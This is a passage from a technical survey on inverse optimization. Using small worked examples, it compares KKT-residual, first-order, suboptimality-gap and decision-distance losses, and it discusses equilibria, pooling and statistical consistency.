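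The residual also depends on how the observer writes the constraints. Listing the stop at 10 twice gives it two multipliers instead of one, which lowers the squared residual for the reading of 9 from 72 to 48. Keshavarz and colleagues suggest treating large residuals as a sign that the model is wrong, but the observer needs a scale to decide what counts as large.

Newer versions have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) sums the squared constraint violation, the squared stationarity residual and the absolute slackness, which have three different units. An observer can weight each term, but then has to choose the weights.

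### The first-order loss

The loss that Bertsimas and colleagues use avoids the mixture. It is the largest improvement that the slope at the observed decision promises for any move within the feasible set:

ℓ(u, y; θ) = max over z in X(u) of ∇f(y, u, θ)·(y − z).

At a reading of 4, the cost has a slope of −2 and the dial can move up 6 more units, so the loss is 2 × 6 = 12. The suboptimality gap is only 1, because the cost stops falling at 5 and then rises.

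We can also write this loss in terms of multipliers. With linear constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, duality turns it into the smallest total slackness,

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·y − bᵢ), over all πᵢ ≥ 0 with Σ πᵢaᵢ = ∇f(y, u, θ).

Stationarity now has to hold exactly, so all the misfit appears as slackness, which is in units of cost. In the example, the multiplier of the upper stop has to be 2 instead of 2/37, and multiplying it by the slack of 6 gives a loss of 12. Measuring x in tenths or listing a constraint twice doesn't change the loss.

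This loss can overstate the gap because it extends the slope in a straight line as far as the constraints allow. The reading of 9 at u = 20 has a slope of −12 and 1 unit of room, so its first-order loss is 12, close to its gap of 11. The reading of 4 also has a first-order loss of 12, but its gap is only 1. If the dial went up to 100, the first-order loss of that reading would be 192, while its gap would still be 1.

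When the objective is linear in the decision, the slope is the same everywhere and the promise is exact. Writing c for the cost vector,

max over z of c·(y − z) = c·y − min over z of c·z,

which is the suboptimality gap. In ROUTES at w = 0.5, both losses are 3 for a traveller who takes B. For curved convex objectives, the first-order loss is never smaller than the gap.

The fitting program is the same as the previous section's program for linear problems, except that the slope at each record replaces the common cost vector. The objective can be nonlinear in x as long as the forward problem stays convex, because the program evaluates the objective's slope only at the recorded decisions. If the slope is linear in θ and the constraints on θ are linear, the fitting program is a linear program. Bertsimas and colleagues also cover feasible sets with curved boundaries, such as intersections of ellipsoids,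 which lead to conic programs that standard solvers can handle.

Both losses need a rule that fixes the scale of the weights, and the choice of rule can determine the result. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) gives an example with two criteria, fitted with the KKT residual. The observed decision scored 13.3 on the first criterion and 9.7 on the second. The predicted solution scored 7.2 and 11.9 under one normalization, and 11.9 and 7.2 when the second weight was fixed at 1. Fixing a weight at 1 also rules out every objective in which that weight is zero, as *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) points out.

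The same thing happens in ROUTES with the traveller who takes the inferior road D one day in ten. The average loss is lowest at w = 1/11 if the observer fixes the weight on tolls at 1, and at w = 2/7 if the observer fixes the weight on time at 1. The true weight, 0.2, lies between these values.

### Equilibria

In a game, each player minimizes her own cost, which depends on what the others do. An outcome y is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower her cost by changing only her own action. In general, there is no single function whose minimum is the equilibrium, so the observer has no overall lowest cost to subtract. But the observer can stack the slopes of the players' costs, each taken with respect to that player's own action, into one vector F(y). If every player's cost is convex in her own action, y is an equilibrium exactly when F(y)·(z − y) ≥ 0 for every feasible z. The first-order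 loss is then defined as before, with F in place of the gradient. If the loss is ε, no player could lower her cost by more than ε by switching to her best response.

Bertsimas and colleagues apply this to two firms that set prices under a legal ceiling. Earlier methods assumed that each firm's marginal revenue with respect to its own price was zero, which need not hold for a firm at the ceiling. The variational inequality covers that case and does not require the equilibrium to be unique.

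The KKT residual also extends to games. *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games* (2021) uses a model by Ratliff and co-authors that adds up the stationarity and slackness residuals of all players.

Traffic is the other main application. In a Wardrop equilibrium, no driver can find a faster route given the current congestion. Here F(y) lists the travel time on each road at the observed flows, and the loss is the total time drivers would save by moving to the fastest routes if congestion stayed as it is. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on the Sioux Falls network, a standard benchmark with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. They made each of 40 records by randomly changing the baseline demands by up to 10%, solving for the equilibrium flows, and then changing those flows by up to 10%. The true travel time rose with the fourth power of the flow, but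 they fitted a cubic. On 500 new equilibria, the first-order loss averaged 6.5% of the lowest total travel time, and the predicted flows were off by about 5.5%.

In *Data-driven Estimation of Origin-Destination Demand and User Cost Functions*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used real speed and road capacity data from Eastern Massachusetts to estimate drivers' cost functions, and then calculated how much drivers lose by choosing routes selfishly instead of coordinating. *Joint Estimation of OD Demands and Cost Functions in Transportation Networks* (2019) explicitly treats this kind of estimation as an inverse variational inequality, with a tolerance for measurement noise.

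Bertsimas and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the loss on new data. If the records are independent, the feasible sets are bounded and every observed decision is feasible, the expected loss on a new record will, with high probability, exceed the average loss on the old ones by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the Sioux Falls test, their bound on the loss for 90% of new records was about 25% above the level in the test data. The guarantee does not cover the parameters. Aswani and colleagues use DIAL to prove that the estimate can converge to a wrong θ with either residual.

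### One program and no forward solves

Both residuals have the practical advantage that the observer never has to solve the forward problem. A single convex program fits all the records, and its size is proportional to their number. Minimizing the distance between observed and predicted decisions usually requires a bilevel method, in which an outer search varies θ and an inner problem computes the decision predicted by each value.

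This saves the most computation when each forward solve is slow, as in inverse optimal control, which infers the objective that a moving body or machine minimizes. But noise there causes trouble for one common version of the KKT method, which requires exact complementary slackness and lets only stationarity fail. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explains that random noise almost never leaves a decision exactly on a constraint, so the constraint's multiplier has to be zero even if the true decision was on it. In DIAL at u = 20, the true setting of 10 has a squared residual of zero under this version. For a reading of 9.99, the squared residual is about 100, because the stop's multiplier must be zero and can't offset any of the slope. The version of Keshavarz and colleagues, which also lets complementary slackness fail, gives about 0.01 for the same reading.

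The evidence on noisy movement data is mixed. The same paper notes good results in practice when the noise is small. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) cites earlier work in which 0.1° of noise in the joint angles caused a KKT-residual method to make large errors in both the parameters and the trajectory. It finds that a different single-level method is fairly robust to noise and 15 times faster than a standard bilevel method, so one can avoid the bilevel search without minimizing the KKT residual. *3DIOC* (2024) uses the KKT conditions for noiseless data from linear systems and recommends a bilevel method for noisy data.

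*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) names the suboptimality gap and the distance between decisions as the two most common losses in inverse optimization generally. The residuals still make sense as a quick first fit, or when the decisions are accurate and the main doubt is about the form of the objective.

### Whole numbers and impossible readings

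Slopes are a poor test of optimality when the decisions are whole numbers. If the dial in DIAL has only whole-number settings, then at u = 0 the setting 4 is optimal for every θ from 7 to 9. At θ = 9 its suboptimality gap is zero, but the slope at 4 is −1, so the squared KKT residual is 0.97 and the first-order loss is 6. Both residuals are zero only at θ = 8, so they penalize other values of θ for which 4 is also optimal.

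If the objective is linear, the first-order loss equals the gap even when decisions must be integers, but the single convex program is then impractical. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) therefore returns to solving the forward problem and taking subgradient steps on the gap.

Measurement error can also produce decisions outside the feasible set, such as the reading of 11 in DIAL at u = 20. At θ = 2 the slope at 11 is zero, so both parts of the KKT residual are zero. For larger θ the squared residual is (θ − 2)²/2, which reaches 32 at the true value of 10. The infeasible reading therefore pulls the estimate towards 2. Adding a term for the constraint violation would not help, since the term would be the same for every θ.

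The first-order loss of this reading is 2 − θ, which is −8 at the true value of θ. If the observer keeps negative losses, the reading favors large values of θ, even though nobody could have made the decision it records. If the observer counts negative losses as zero, the reading has no effect on the choice among values of θ above 2.

Bertsimas and colleagues assume that all observations are feasible and suggest processing the data beforehand if they are not. Moving the 11 back to 10 makes both losses zero for every candidate θ, which is correct because all the candidates predict 10 at this signal. The reading of 9 is just as wrong, but this correction does not change it because it is feasible. For the reading of 9, the first-order loss is 2 + θ and the squared KKT residual is (2 + θ)²/2. Both are smallest at θ = 0, the candidate furthest from the truth.

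## The distance between predicted and observed decisions

An observer who wants to predict what people will do can compare predictions directly with what they did. The decision-distance loss is the squared distance from the observed decision y to the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate θ:

ℓ(u, y; θ) = min over x in S(u, θ) of ‖y − x‖².

Aswani and colleagues fit θ by minimizing the average distance between predicted and observed decisions over the records. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call this distance the predictability loss and consider it the best suited to predicting decisions.

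In DIAL, the candidate θ predicts a setting of θ/2 when u = 0 and 10 when u = 20. All four readings are 1 unit away from the prediction of the true θ, so each has a loss of 1, including the reading of 9, whose suboptimality gap was 11. The two readings at u = 20 have a loss of 1 under every candidate, so they don't affect the estimate. The other two contribute (4 − θ/2)² + (6 − θ/2)², which is smallest at the true value, θ = 10. The section on statistical consistency explains when minimizing this loss recovers the true value in general.

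### Flat stretches and jumps

In ROUTES, the roads can be written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so any two are a squared distance of 2 apart. For a traveller who takes B, the loss is 2 when w is below 1/11, 0 from 1/11 to 2/7, and 2 above that. The slope of the loss is zero at w = 0.5, so an observer who starts there cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower w. The suboptimality gap has a slope of 14 at w = 0.5.

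The flatness helps with the traveller who takes the inferior road D one day in ten. No weight predicts D, so as long as each prediction is a single road, that record adds the same amount to the loss for every w. The choice of weight then depends only on the nine records of B, which every weight from 1/11 to 2/7 fits equally well, whereas minimizing the gap gave only 1/11.

In other linear problems too, the optimal decision stays at one corner of the feasible set while θ changes a little, and then jumps to another. Aswani and colleagues prove that the average loss is continuous if the forward objective is strictly convex, because the optimal decision is then unique and moves gradually. Without strict convexity the loss can jump, and at the jump it takes the lower value. At w = 2/7, for example, A and B tie, so the loss for a traveller who takes B is zero, even though a solver might return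 A.

Fitting is a two-level problem:

minimize (1/N) Σ ‖yⱼ − xⱼ‖² over θ and all the xⱼ, subject to xⱼ being in S(uⱼ, θ).

Each xⱼ is an estimate of the decision behind a noisy record, and it must solve its own optimization problem. The usual approach replaces that requirement with the KKT conditions. Complementary slackness then requires that, for every constraint of every record, either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. With 50 constraints per record and 100 records, that makes 5,000 either-or choices.

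Aswani and colleagues use strong duality instead, which gives a convex problem for any fixed θ. They also let each xⱼ miss optimality by up to a small tolerance ε, which makes the loss continuous in θ. At w = 0.3 in ROUTES, A costs 7.2 and B costs 7.4. With ε = 0.1, an even mixture of A and B is acceptable, and the loss for a traveller who takes B falls from 2 to 0.5. As ε shrinks to zero, the best-fitting parameters approach those of the exact loss. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) gives a similar result for linear problems. The observer still has to search over θ, and Aswani and colleagues' enumeration method is practical for at most four or five parameters. Fenchel–Young losses also remove the jumps, but by smoothing the forward problem itself.

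### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the decision distance is NP-hard even when every forward problem is convex. Their proof starts from a problem that Hillar and Lim had already shown to be NP-hard. Take a three-dimensional table of numbers ψ, with one entry for each triple (α, β, γ), and find three lists of numbers a, b and c whose products come closest to it:

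minimize Σ (ψ_αβγ − a_α b_β c_γ)².

This is the best rank-1 approximation of an order-3 tensor. To state it as an inverse optimization problem, let the signal be a cell (α, β, γ) of the table, chosen uniformly at random, and let θ consist of the three lists. The person minimizes (x − a_α b_β c_γ)² over all numbers x, so the predicted decision is the product a_α b_β c_γ. The observed decision is the table entry ψ_αβγ. The expected decision distance is then the approximation error divided by the number of cells, so any fast method for fitting θ would also solve the tensor problem fast.

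The forward problem in this proof is trivial, and the difficulty comes from multiplying the parameters together, so the proof does not cover the simpler case of an objective that is linear in θ. Aswani and colleagues point out that for linear forward problems, the fit is a quadratic bilevel program, a class that is NP-hard in general. But some cases are easy. If the predicted decision is θ + u, the fit is ordinary least squares, and the best θ is the average of y − u.

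### A ranking of three losses

If minimizing the decision distance is too slow, the observer can minimize a convex loss that limits it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compare this to training a classifier, where it is common to minimize a convex penalty instead of the number of errors. They prove that, for any feasible observed decision,

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality gap ≥ (γ/2) × decision distance.

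The number γ measures the least curvature of the candidate objective. It is the largest number for which

f(z) − f(x) ≥ ∇f(x)·(z − x) + (γ/2)‖z − x‖²

holds for all feasible x and z. A convex objective always satisfies this with γ = 0.

The first inequality in the ranking follows from setting x = y and dropping the curvature term, which gives f(y) − f(z) ≤ ∇f(y)·(y − z) for every feasible z. The largest value of the left side is the gap, and the largest value of the right side is the first-order loss.

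For the second, set x = x*, where x* is an optimal decision, and z = y. The gap is at least ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) + (γ/2)‖y − x*‖². The first term is nonnegative because no feasible move away from an optimal decision initially lowers the cost. The gap is therefore at least (γ/2)‖y − x*‖², and the decision distance is at most ‖y − x*‖².

In DIAL the only curved term is x², so γ = 2 and γ/2 = 1. At the true θ, the three losses are:

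| Signal u | Reading | First-order loss | Suboptimality gap | Decision distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 11 | −8 | −9 | 1 |

The first three rows follow the ranking, and in the first two the gap equals its lower bound. The reading of 11 is infeasible, so it violates the second inequality.

With a linear objective, γ is zero, and the second inequality guarantees only that the gap is not negative. A small gap therefore doesn't imply a small decision distance. In ROUTES at w = 0.29, a traveller who takes B has a gap of only 0.06, but the predicted road is A and the decision distance is 2. Moving w closer to 2/7 makes the gap as small as we like without changing the distance. The shift schedules of Holani, Gupta and colleagues had the same problem.

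Adding a curved term to the forward problem restores a proven upper bound on the distance to the expert's decisions. *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* (2026) fits a cost that includes a squared term and minimizes the duality gap instead of the decision distance, which leaves the solver with fewer products of unknowns.

### Robust fitting with a guarantee

The ranking applies to one record at a time. To draw conclusions about future decisions, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues combine it with their robust version of the gap. They measure the distance between two data distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one distribution into the other. Each θ has a worst-case average gap, the largest over all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the data. Let Ĵ be the smallest of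 these worst-case gaps over all θ.

Suppose noise has moved the distribution of the records by at most ε₀ from the distribution of exact decisions, and extreme values are rare enough. If ε is at least ε₀ plus an allowance for sampling error, the distribution of exact decisions lies within the radius with probability at least 1 − β, where the observer chooses the failure rate β. The expected gap on a new exact decision is then at most Ĵ, and by the ranking the expected decision distance is at most 2Ĵ/γ. The first-order loss gives a guarantee of the same form, but its Ĵ is at least as large, so the gap is the better choice.

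The allowance for sampling error shrinks very slowly when there are many variables. With 10 signal variables and 10 decision variables, halving it takes about a million times as many records. In their experiments, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore choose the radius ε by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on records left out of the fit. A radius chosen this way need not satisfy the theorem's condition.

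Infeasible readings also limit how small the radius can be. In DIAL, one reading in four lies 1 unit outside the feasible set, so any distribution of feasible settings is at least 0.25 away from the data. A radius below 0.25 would exclude all such distributions.

One experiment used linear costs, 10 signal variables and 10 decision variables. The bilevel fit, which minimizes the decision distance directly, found no solution when given more than 10 records. The robust gap fit predicted new exact decisions better than both the bilevel fit and the ordinary first-order fit, even when measured by decision distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that robustness may matter more than using the correct loss. This comparison is limited evidence for that conclusion, because they stopped the bilevel solver after 2,000 iterations. The improvement over the first-order fit was also modest.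 With 10 records, the average decision distance fell from 0.61 to 0.56 in problems with 10 decision variables, and with 50 decision variables the two methods were practically equal. When the aim was to predict people's imperfect choices instead of their best ones, the first-order fit usually had a slightly smaller decision distance.

### The ranking in games

*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) extends the suboptimality gap to games. The loss sums, over all players, the most each player could reduce her cost by changing her action while the others keep to their observed actions. It is convex if the costs are linear in θ, and evaluating it requires only each player's best response, without solving for an equilibrium.

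The ranking becomes

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality gap ≥ (μ − L/2) × decision distance,

where the decision distance is now the squared distance to the nearest predicted equilibrium. As before, F(x) stacks the slopes of the players' costs, each with respect to her own action. The number μ is the largest one for which (F(x) − F(z))·(x − z) ≥ μ‖x − z‖² for all feasible x and z. L limits how fast the slope of a player's cost can change as she changes her own action.

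To prove the second inequality, let each player in turn switch from her observed action to her part of an equilibrium x*. Her objective falls by at least the decrease predicted by the slope at y, minus a correction for curvature. Summed over all players, the predicted decreases equal F(y)·(y − x*), which is at least μ‖y − x*‖², and the corrections are at most (L/2)‖y − x*‖². The total decrease is therefore at least (μ − L/2)‖y − x*‖². With a single player in DIAL, μ and L are both 2, which gives the same constant of 1 as before. If μ is no greater than L/2, the bound gives no information.

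When each player's cost is linear in her own action, the gap equals the first-order loss. Feik and colleagues state a lower bound with the constant μ for this case. But if two outcomes differ only in one player's action, the slope of her cost is the same at both, so (F(x) − F(z))·(x − z) is zero. Hence μ is zero, and the bound is uninformative, as it was for one person with a linear objective.

Their experiment simulates 20 firms that decide how much to sell in seven markets. For each of 50 random games, they fitted the unknown costs and demand to 20 noisy equilibria and then predicted new ones. With almost no noise, both losses gave nearly perfect predictions. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the equilibrium quantities, the first-order fit's error rose sharply, while the gap fit's error grew slowly. In the noisy case, more data made the first-order fit worse. Feik and colleagues attribute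 this to flattening: parameters that make all the slopes small also make the first-order loss small, but they bring μ close to zero, and the loss then no longer limits the prediction error. The gap fit kept a positive constant at every noise level they tested. This is good evidence for preferring the gap in games with curved costs, although the fitted model always had the correct form.

### Pooling repeated observations

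Minimizing the decision distance directly is much easier when all the records are noisy observations of the same decision. For example, a patient might record her meals every day while her dietary needs and preferences stay the same. The usual formulation estimates a separate decision for each of the K records. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* uses a single decision z for all of them and requires it to be optimal under some candidate. Since

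Σ ‖yₖ − z‖² = K‖z − ȳ‖² + a constant,

only the average record ȳ matters, and the size of the problem does not depend on K.

In a linear problem where any nonzero cost vector is allowed, a feasible decision is optimal for some cost vector exactly when it lies on the boundary of the feasible set. If ȳ is outside the feasible set, the estimate is the nearest feasible point, which the observer can find by solving one convex program. If ȳ is strictly inside, the observer finds the nearest feasible point on each constraint and keeps the closest.

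The error bound follows from the triangle inequality. The true decision z₀ is one of the allowed choices of z, so the estimate ẑ is at least as close to ȳ as z₀ is, which gives ‖ẑ − z₀‖ ≤ 2‖ȳ − z₀‖. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected distance from ẑ to z₀ is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared length of an error. In DIAL σ is 1, so K = 100 readings at the same signal give a bound of 0.2.

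Some common kinds of data violate the condition that errors average zero. If a linear problem has a unique optimum and every recorded decision is feasible, the errors can only point into the feasible set, so they do not cancel. Correcting infeasible readings beforehand also keeps the errors from averaging zero. In DIAL at u = 20, the readings 9 and 11 average to the true setting, 10, but moving the 11 back to 10 lowers the average to 9.5.

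The table shows median run times in seconds for linear problems with 20 variables. "Limit" means that more than half of the runs reached ten minutes.

| Method | 10 records | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, squared distance | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Pooled, absolute distance | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Separate decisions, standard form | 1.1 | limit | limit | not run |
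| Separate decisions, shared multipliers | 0.14 | 1.5 | 28.3 | limit |
| KKT residual | 0.02 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Suboptimality gap | 0.02 | 0.23 | 3.4 | 194 |

With 50 variables and 10,000 records, the pooled fit took 8 milliseconds for squared distance and 8 seconds for absolute distance. The times in the last row of the table are longer than necessary because the program used separate multipliers for each record, when one set would have been enough. Quadratic objectives remain hard to fit even with pooling. With 50 variables, every run with squared distance reached the time limit.

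Pooling was also more accurate. In problems with 10 variables, the median error of the pooled decision, summed over the variables, fell from 1.5 with 10 records to 0.06 with 10,000. The median error of the average of the separately estimated decisions stayed between 3.6 and 3.8. Averaging did not remove the error because the true decision was a corner, and each separate estimate could miss it only in certain directions.

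But when the researchers gave the learned cost vector to a forward solver, the median error of the resulting decision was between 66 and 81. The learned cost vector makes every point on a face of the feasible set optimal, and the solver may return any corner of that face. The decision distance is measured only to the nearest optimal decision, so it can be small even when the learned objective is a poor guide for choosing decisions. More records of the same decision would not identify the true cost vector, because every vector in the compatible cone explains that decision equally well.

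### How good is the fit?

The decision distance has squared units of the decision, and by itself a value of 1 says little about whether the model is any good. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019) propose a relative measure for one observed decision in a linear problem, modelled on the R² of regression. They call it the coefficient of complementarity:

ρ = 1 − (distance to the nearest decision that some cost vector makes optimal) / (average over the constraints of the distance to the nearest feasible point on that constraint).

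The distances are not squared. The numerator is the error of the best fit, and the denominator is the average error of an observer who picks a constraint at random and uses the cost vector perpendicular to it. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the best fit is no better than a random pick. One variant replaces distance with the absolute suboptimality gap, and another uses the relative gap.

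Suppose a person sets two dials, each from 0 to 10, to minimize a linear cost, and the observer reads (1, 4). The distances to the four limits are 1, 9, 4 and 6. The smallest is 1 and the average is 5, so ρ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If the reading were (5, 5), all four distances would be 5, so ρ would be 0.

Like R², ρ never falls when the observer allows more components of the cost vector to be nonzero, so a higher value alone does not justify a more complicated model. ρ also depends on constraints that are irrelevant to the decision. If the first dial went up to 100, the same reading of (1, 4) would have ρ ≈ 0.96, even though the fit error would be unchanged. ρ is therefore safest for comparing candidate models on the same feasible set, which is how Chan, Lee and Terekhov use it in production planning and cancer therapy.

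## Statistical consistency when decisions are observed with noise

On noisy data the losses have different minima, and more records need not bring those minima together. Aswani and colleagues therefore ask which estimates approach the right answer as the number of records grows. They use two standards, both based on the expected decision distance,

Q(θ) = E[min over x in S(u, θ) of ‖y − x‖²],

which is the average squared error that θ would make in predicting new records.

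- An estimate is risk consistent if its Q converges to the lowest Q among all the candidates.
- An estimate is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters, θ₀.

Estimation consistency requires a true θ₀ among the candidates, but risk consistency still makes sense when the model is wrong, because some candidate always predicts best, or nearly so. In DIAL, Q(θ) = 1 + (10 − θ)²/8. The 1 is the variance of the reading error, which no candidate can predict. Only θ = 10 attains the minimum of 1, so an estimate that converges to any other value is neither risk consistent nor estimation consistent.

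### When the data can reveal θ

No loss can find θ₀ if another candidate predicts the same decisions. Aswani and colleagues rule this out with an identifiability condition, which has three parts:

1. Each observed decision is an optimal decision under θ₀ plus an error. The error has mean zero and finite variance, and it is independent of both the signal and the optimal decision.
2. For every other candidate θ, signals at which θ and θ₀ predict different decisions occur with positive probability.
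3. Each candidate predicts a single decision, except at signals that have probability zero.

The second part can easily fail when decisions are constrained. Suppose a person minimizes (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1, and θ lies between 0 and 2. A decision of 1 is then optimal for every θ from 1 to 2, so repeating the observation does not distinguish these values. A varying signal can help. If the person minimizes (x − θ − u)² instead and u is sometimes −1, the decision at that signal is θ − 1, which reveals θ. DIAL meets the condition because of the records at u = 0. ROUTES does not, since observations from one fixed list of roads can never narrow w down further than the interval from 1/11 to 2/7. Narrowing it further would require observing the traveller's choices under other times and tolls.

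If the condition holds, and the feasible sets and the set of candidates are bounded, minimizing the average decision distance is estimation consistent. To see why, write x₀ for the true decision, x(θ) for the predicted one and e for the error, so that y = x₀ + e. Expanding the square gives

Q(θ) = E‖x₀ − x(θ)‖² + E‖e‖².

The cross term 2e·(x₀ − x(θ)) averages to zero because e has mean zero and is independent of x₀ − x(θ). The noise therefore adds the same amount to Q for every candidate and cannot change which one is best. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (Li, Wu and Mao, 2025) uses the same identity to show that lowering Q is equivalent to bringing predicted decisions closer to the true ones.

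Risk consistency also holds when the model is wrong, provided the forward objective is strictly convex. Without strict convexity, Q can jump, as it does in ROUTES at w = 2/7. An estimate can then get ever closer to the jump while staying on the wrong side of it. For such problems, Aswani and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which a prediction counts as correct if it is within a small fixed tolerance of optimal.

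### Four records that mislead two losses

Aswani and colleagues prove that the first-order loss and the KKT residual are not consistent. In the proof, they replace negative values of the first-order loss with zero and square the loss before averaging it. The table gives both losses for the four equally frequent records from DIAL, over the range of θ that contains each minimum.

| Signal u | Reading | First-order loss, θ from 8 to 10 | Squared KKT residual, θ from 2 to 8 |
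|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6(θ − 8) | (16/17)(8 − θ)² |
| 0 | 6 | 6(12 − θ) | (36/37)(12 − θ)² |
| 20 | 9 | 2 + θ | (2 + θ)²/2 |
| 20 | 11 | 0 | (θ − 2)²/2 |

The squared first-order losses add up to

36(θ − 8)² + 36(12 − θ)² + (2 + θ)².

The first two terms alone are smallest at θ = 10, the true value. The third term increases with θ, so adding it moves the minimizer below 10. Setting the slope to zero gives 146θ = 1436, so θ = 718/73 ≈ 9.84.

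In the KKT column, the last two entries add up to θ² + 4, which is smallest at θ = 0. Adding the first two entries moves the minimum to θ = 12080/1833 ≈ 6.59.

As the observer collects more records, the share of each kind approaches one quarter, so the estimates converge to 9.84 and 6.59. Their expected prediction errors converge to 1.003 and 2.45, whereas the error at the true θ is 1. The first estimate's error is only 0.003 higher than that, but more data does not remove the difference.

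### How the stops cause the error

The records at u = 20 contain no information about θ, and they do not affect the decision-distance estimate. The other two losses, however, use the slope of the cost at the reading, which changes with θ. At a reading of 9 the slope is −(2 + θ), so a larger θ makes the cost fall faster there and a decision of 9 look worse. Minimizing either loss therefore lowers the estimate of θ, which makes the misread value look like a more reasonable decision. The reading of 11 does not offset this, because it adds nothing to the first-order loss and also pulls the KKT estimate down.

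Aswani and colleagues' general explanation is that both methods minimize the suboptimality of the noisy observations, whereas the noise shifts the decisions themselves. They add that this mismatch is greatest when the true decision lies on the boundary of the feasible set.

That is true of the KKT residual in DIAL. If the dial went up to 100, the true settings would be 5 and 15, far from the upper stop, and the KKT estimate would tend to 9.98. But the first-order estimate would get worse, tending to 8.07, because this loss grows with the room left in the direction of falling cost. A reading that is too low leaves 86 or 96 units of room above it, while one that is too high leaves 6 or 16 units below it, so low readings dominate the fit. On the original dial, the first-order estimate comes close to the truth only because the readings of 4 and 6 happen to have the same room, 6 units.

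### The gap with and without its sign

The counterexample does not cover the suboptimality gap. A direct calculation, which is not in the paper by Aswani and colleagues, extends it. On the four records the gaps are (4 − θ/2)², (6 − θ/2)², 1 + θ and, for the infeasible reading of 11, 1 − θ. The last two add up to 2, whatever θ is. The average gap is therefore

1 + (10 − θ)²/8,

which is exactly Q(θ), and it is smallest at the true value.

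This depends on counting the gap at the reading of 11 as negative. If the observer counts negative gaps as zero, the total becomes (10 − θ)²/2 + 3 + θ, which is smallest at θ = 9. Moving the reading of 11 back to 10 before fitting has the same effect, since a reading of 10 has a gap of zero. Noise that keeps every reading in the feasible set also has this effect, for instance if the readings at u = 20 are 9 and 10. The absolute gap of Chan and colleagues changes the gap at 11 from 1 − θ to θ − 1, which moves the minimum to θ = 8.

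The next table lists the limits. The last column is for a dial that goes up to 100, where every reading is feasible and all the gaps are positive.

| Loss | Limit of the estimate | Expected prediction error | Limit if the dial went up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision distance | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Gap, negative values kept | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| First-order loss, squared | 9.84 | 1.003 | 8.07 |
| Gap, negative values set to zero | 9 | 1.125 | 10 |
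| Gap, absolute value | 8 | 1.5 | 10 |
| KKT residual, squared | 6.59 | 2.45 | 9.98 |

Cleaning the data can therefore improve the estimate from one loss and worsen the estimate from another. Moving the 11 back to 10 improves the KKT estimate from 6.59 to 7.54 but worsens the gap estimate from 10 to 9. The linear program for fitting the gap keeps negative values unless the observer adds a rule to remove them.

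### A correct part and a noise part

The same calculation works for any forward problem. Adding and subtracting the cost of the true decision x₀ splits the expected gap in two:

E[f(x₀, u, θ) − min over x in X(u) of f(x, u, θ)] + E[f(y, u, θ) − f(x₀, u, θ)].

The first part is the gap that the observer would compute from the true decisions, which is zero at θ₀ and never negative. Aswani and colleagues prove that it is positive for every other θ if the identifiability condition holds and the objective is smooth and strictly convex. The second part is the average amount by which the noise raises the candidate objective. The expected gap is smallest at θ₀ if this amount is the same for every θ. If it changes with θ, the minimum usually moves, because the first part, when smooth, is flat at θ₀, and even a small slope in the second part can shift the minimum.

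When the objective is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(x, u), the noise part is θ·E[φ(y, u) − φ(x₀, u)]. Noise is therefore harmless if it does not change the average of any feature whose weight is unknown.

If the cost is linear in the decision, the features are the components of the decision, so errors that average zero do not move the minimum of the loss. The same is true in DIAL because θ multiplies −x, and the noise part is the constant 1. If the readings at u = 20 are instead 9 and 10, their average error is −1/2. The noise part then contains a term θ/2 at that signal, or θ/4 overall, and adding it to (10 − θ)²/8 moves the minimum from θ = 10 to θ = 9.

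The thermostat cost, θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)², is less favourable. The unknown weight θ₁ multiplies a square, and noise with variance σ² raises the average of that square by σ² even if the errors average to zero. Across both squares, noise adds (1 + θ₁)σ² to the average gap, which favours small values of θ₁. When the predicted set-point lies between the limits, the gap is 1 + θ₁ times the squared prediction error, so an observer can reduce the gap by lowering θ₁ even if the predictions get slightly worse.

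In ROUTES, taking road D one day in ten raises the traveller's average time by 0.5 and average toll by 0.1, so the noise part is 0.1 + 0.4w. The correct part is zero for all weights from 1/11 to 2/7. Among these weights, the loss is therefore lowest where the noise part is lowest, at w = 1/11, the compromise weight found earlier.

Minimizing the decision distance can also give a wrong estimate when the errors do not average zero. Suppose u = 10 in DIAL, so the true setting is 10, and the readings are 9 and 10. Each candidate θ predicts (θ + 10)/2. Both the gap and the decision distance are smallest when this prediction equals 9.5, which gives θ = 9. The pooled estimate in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* can fail in the same way when every record is feasible.

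### What the literature says about the gap

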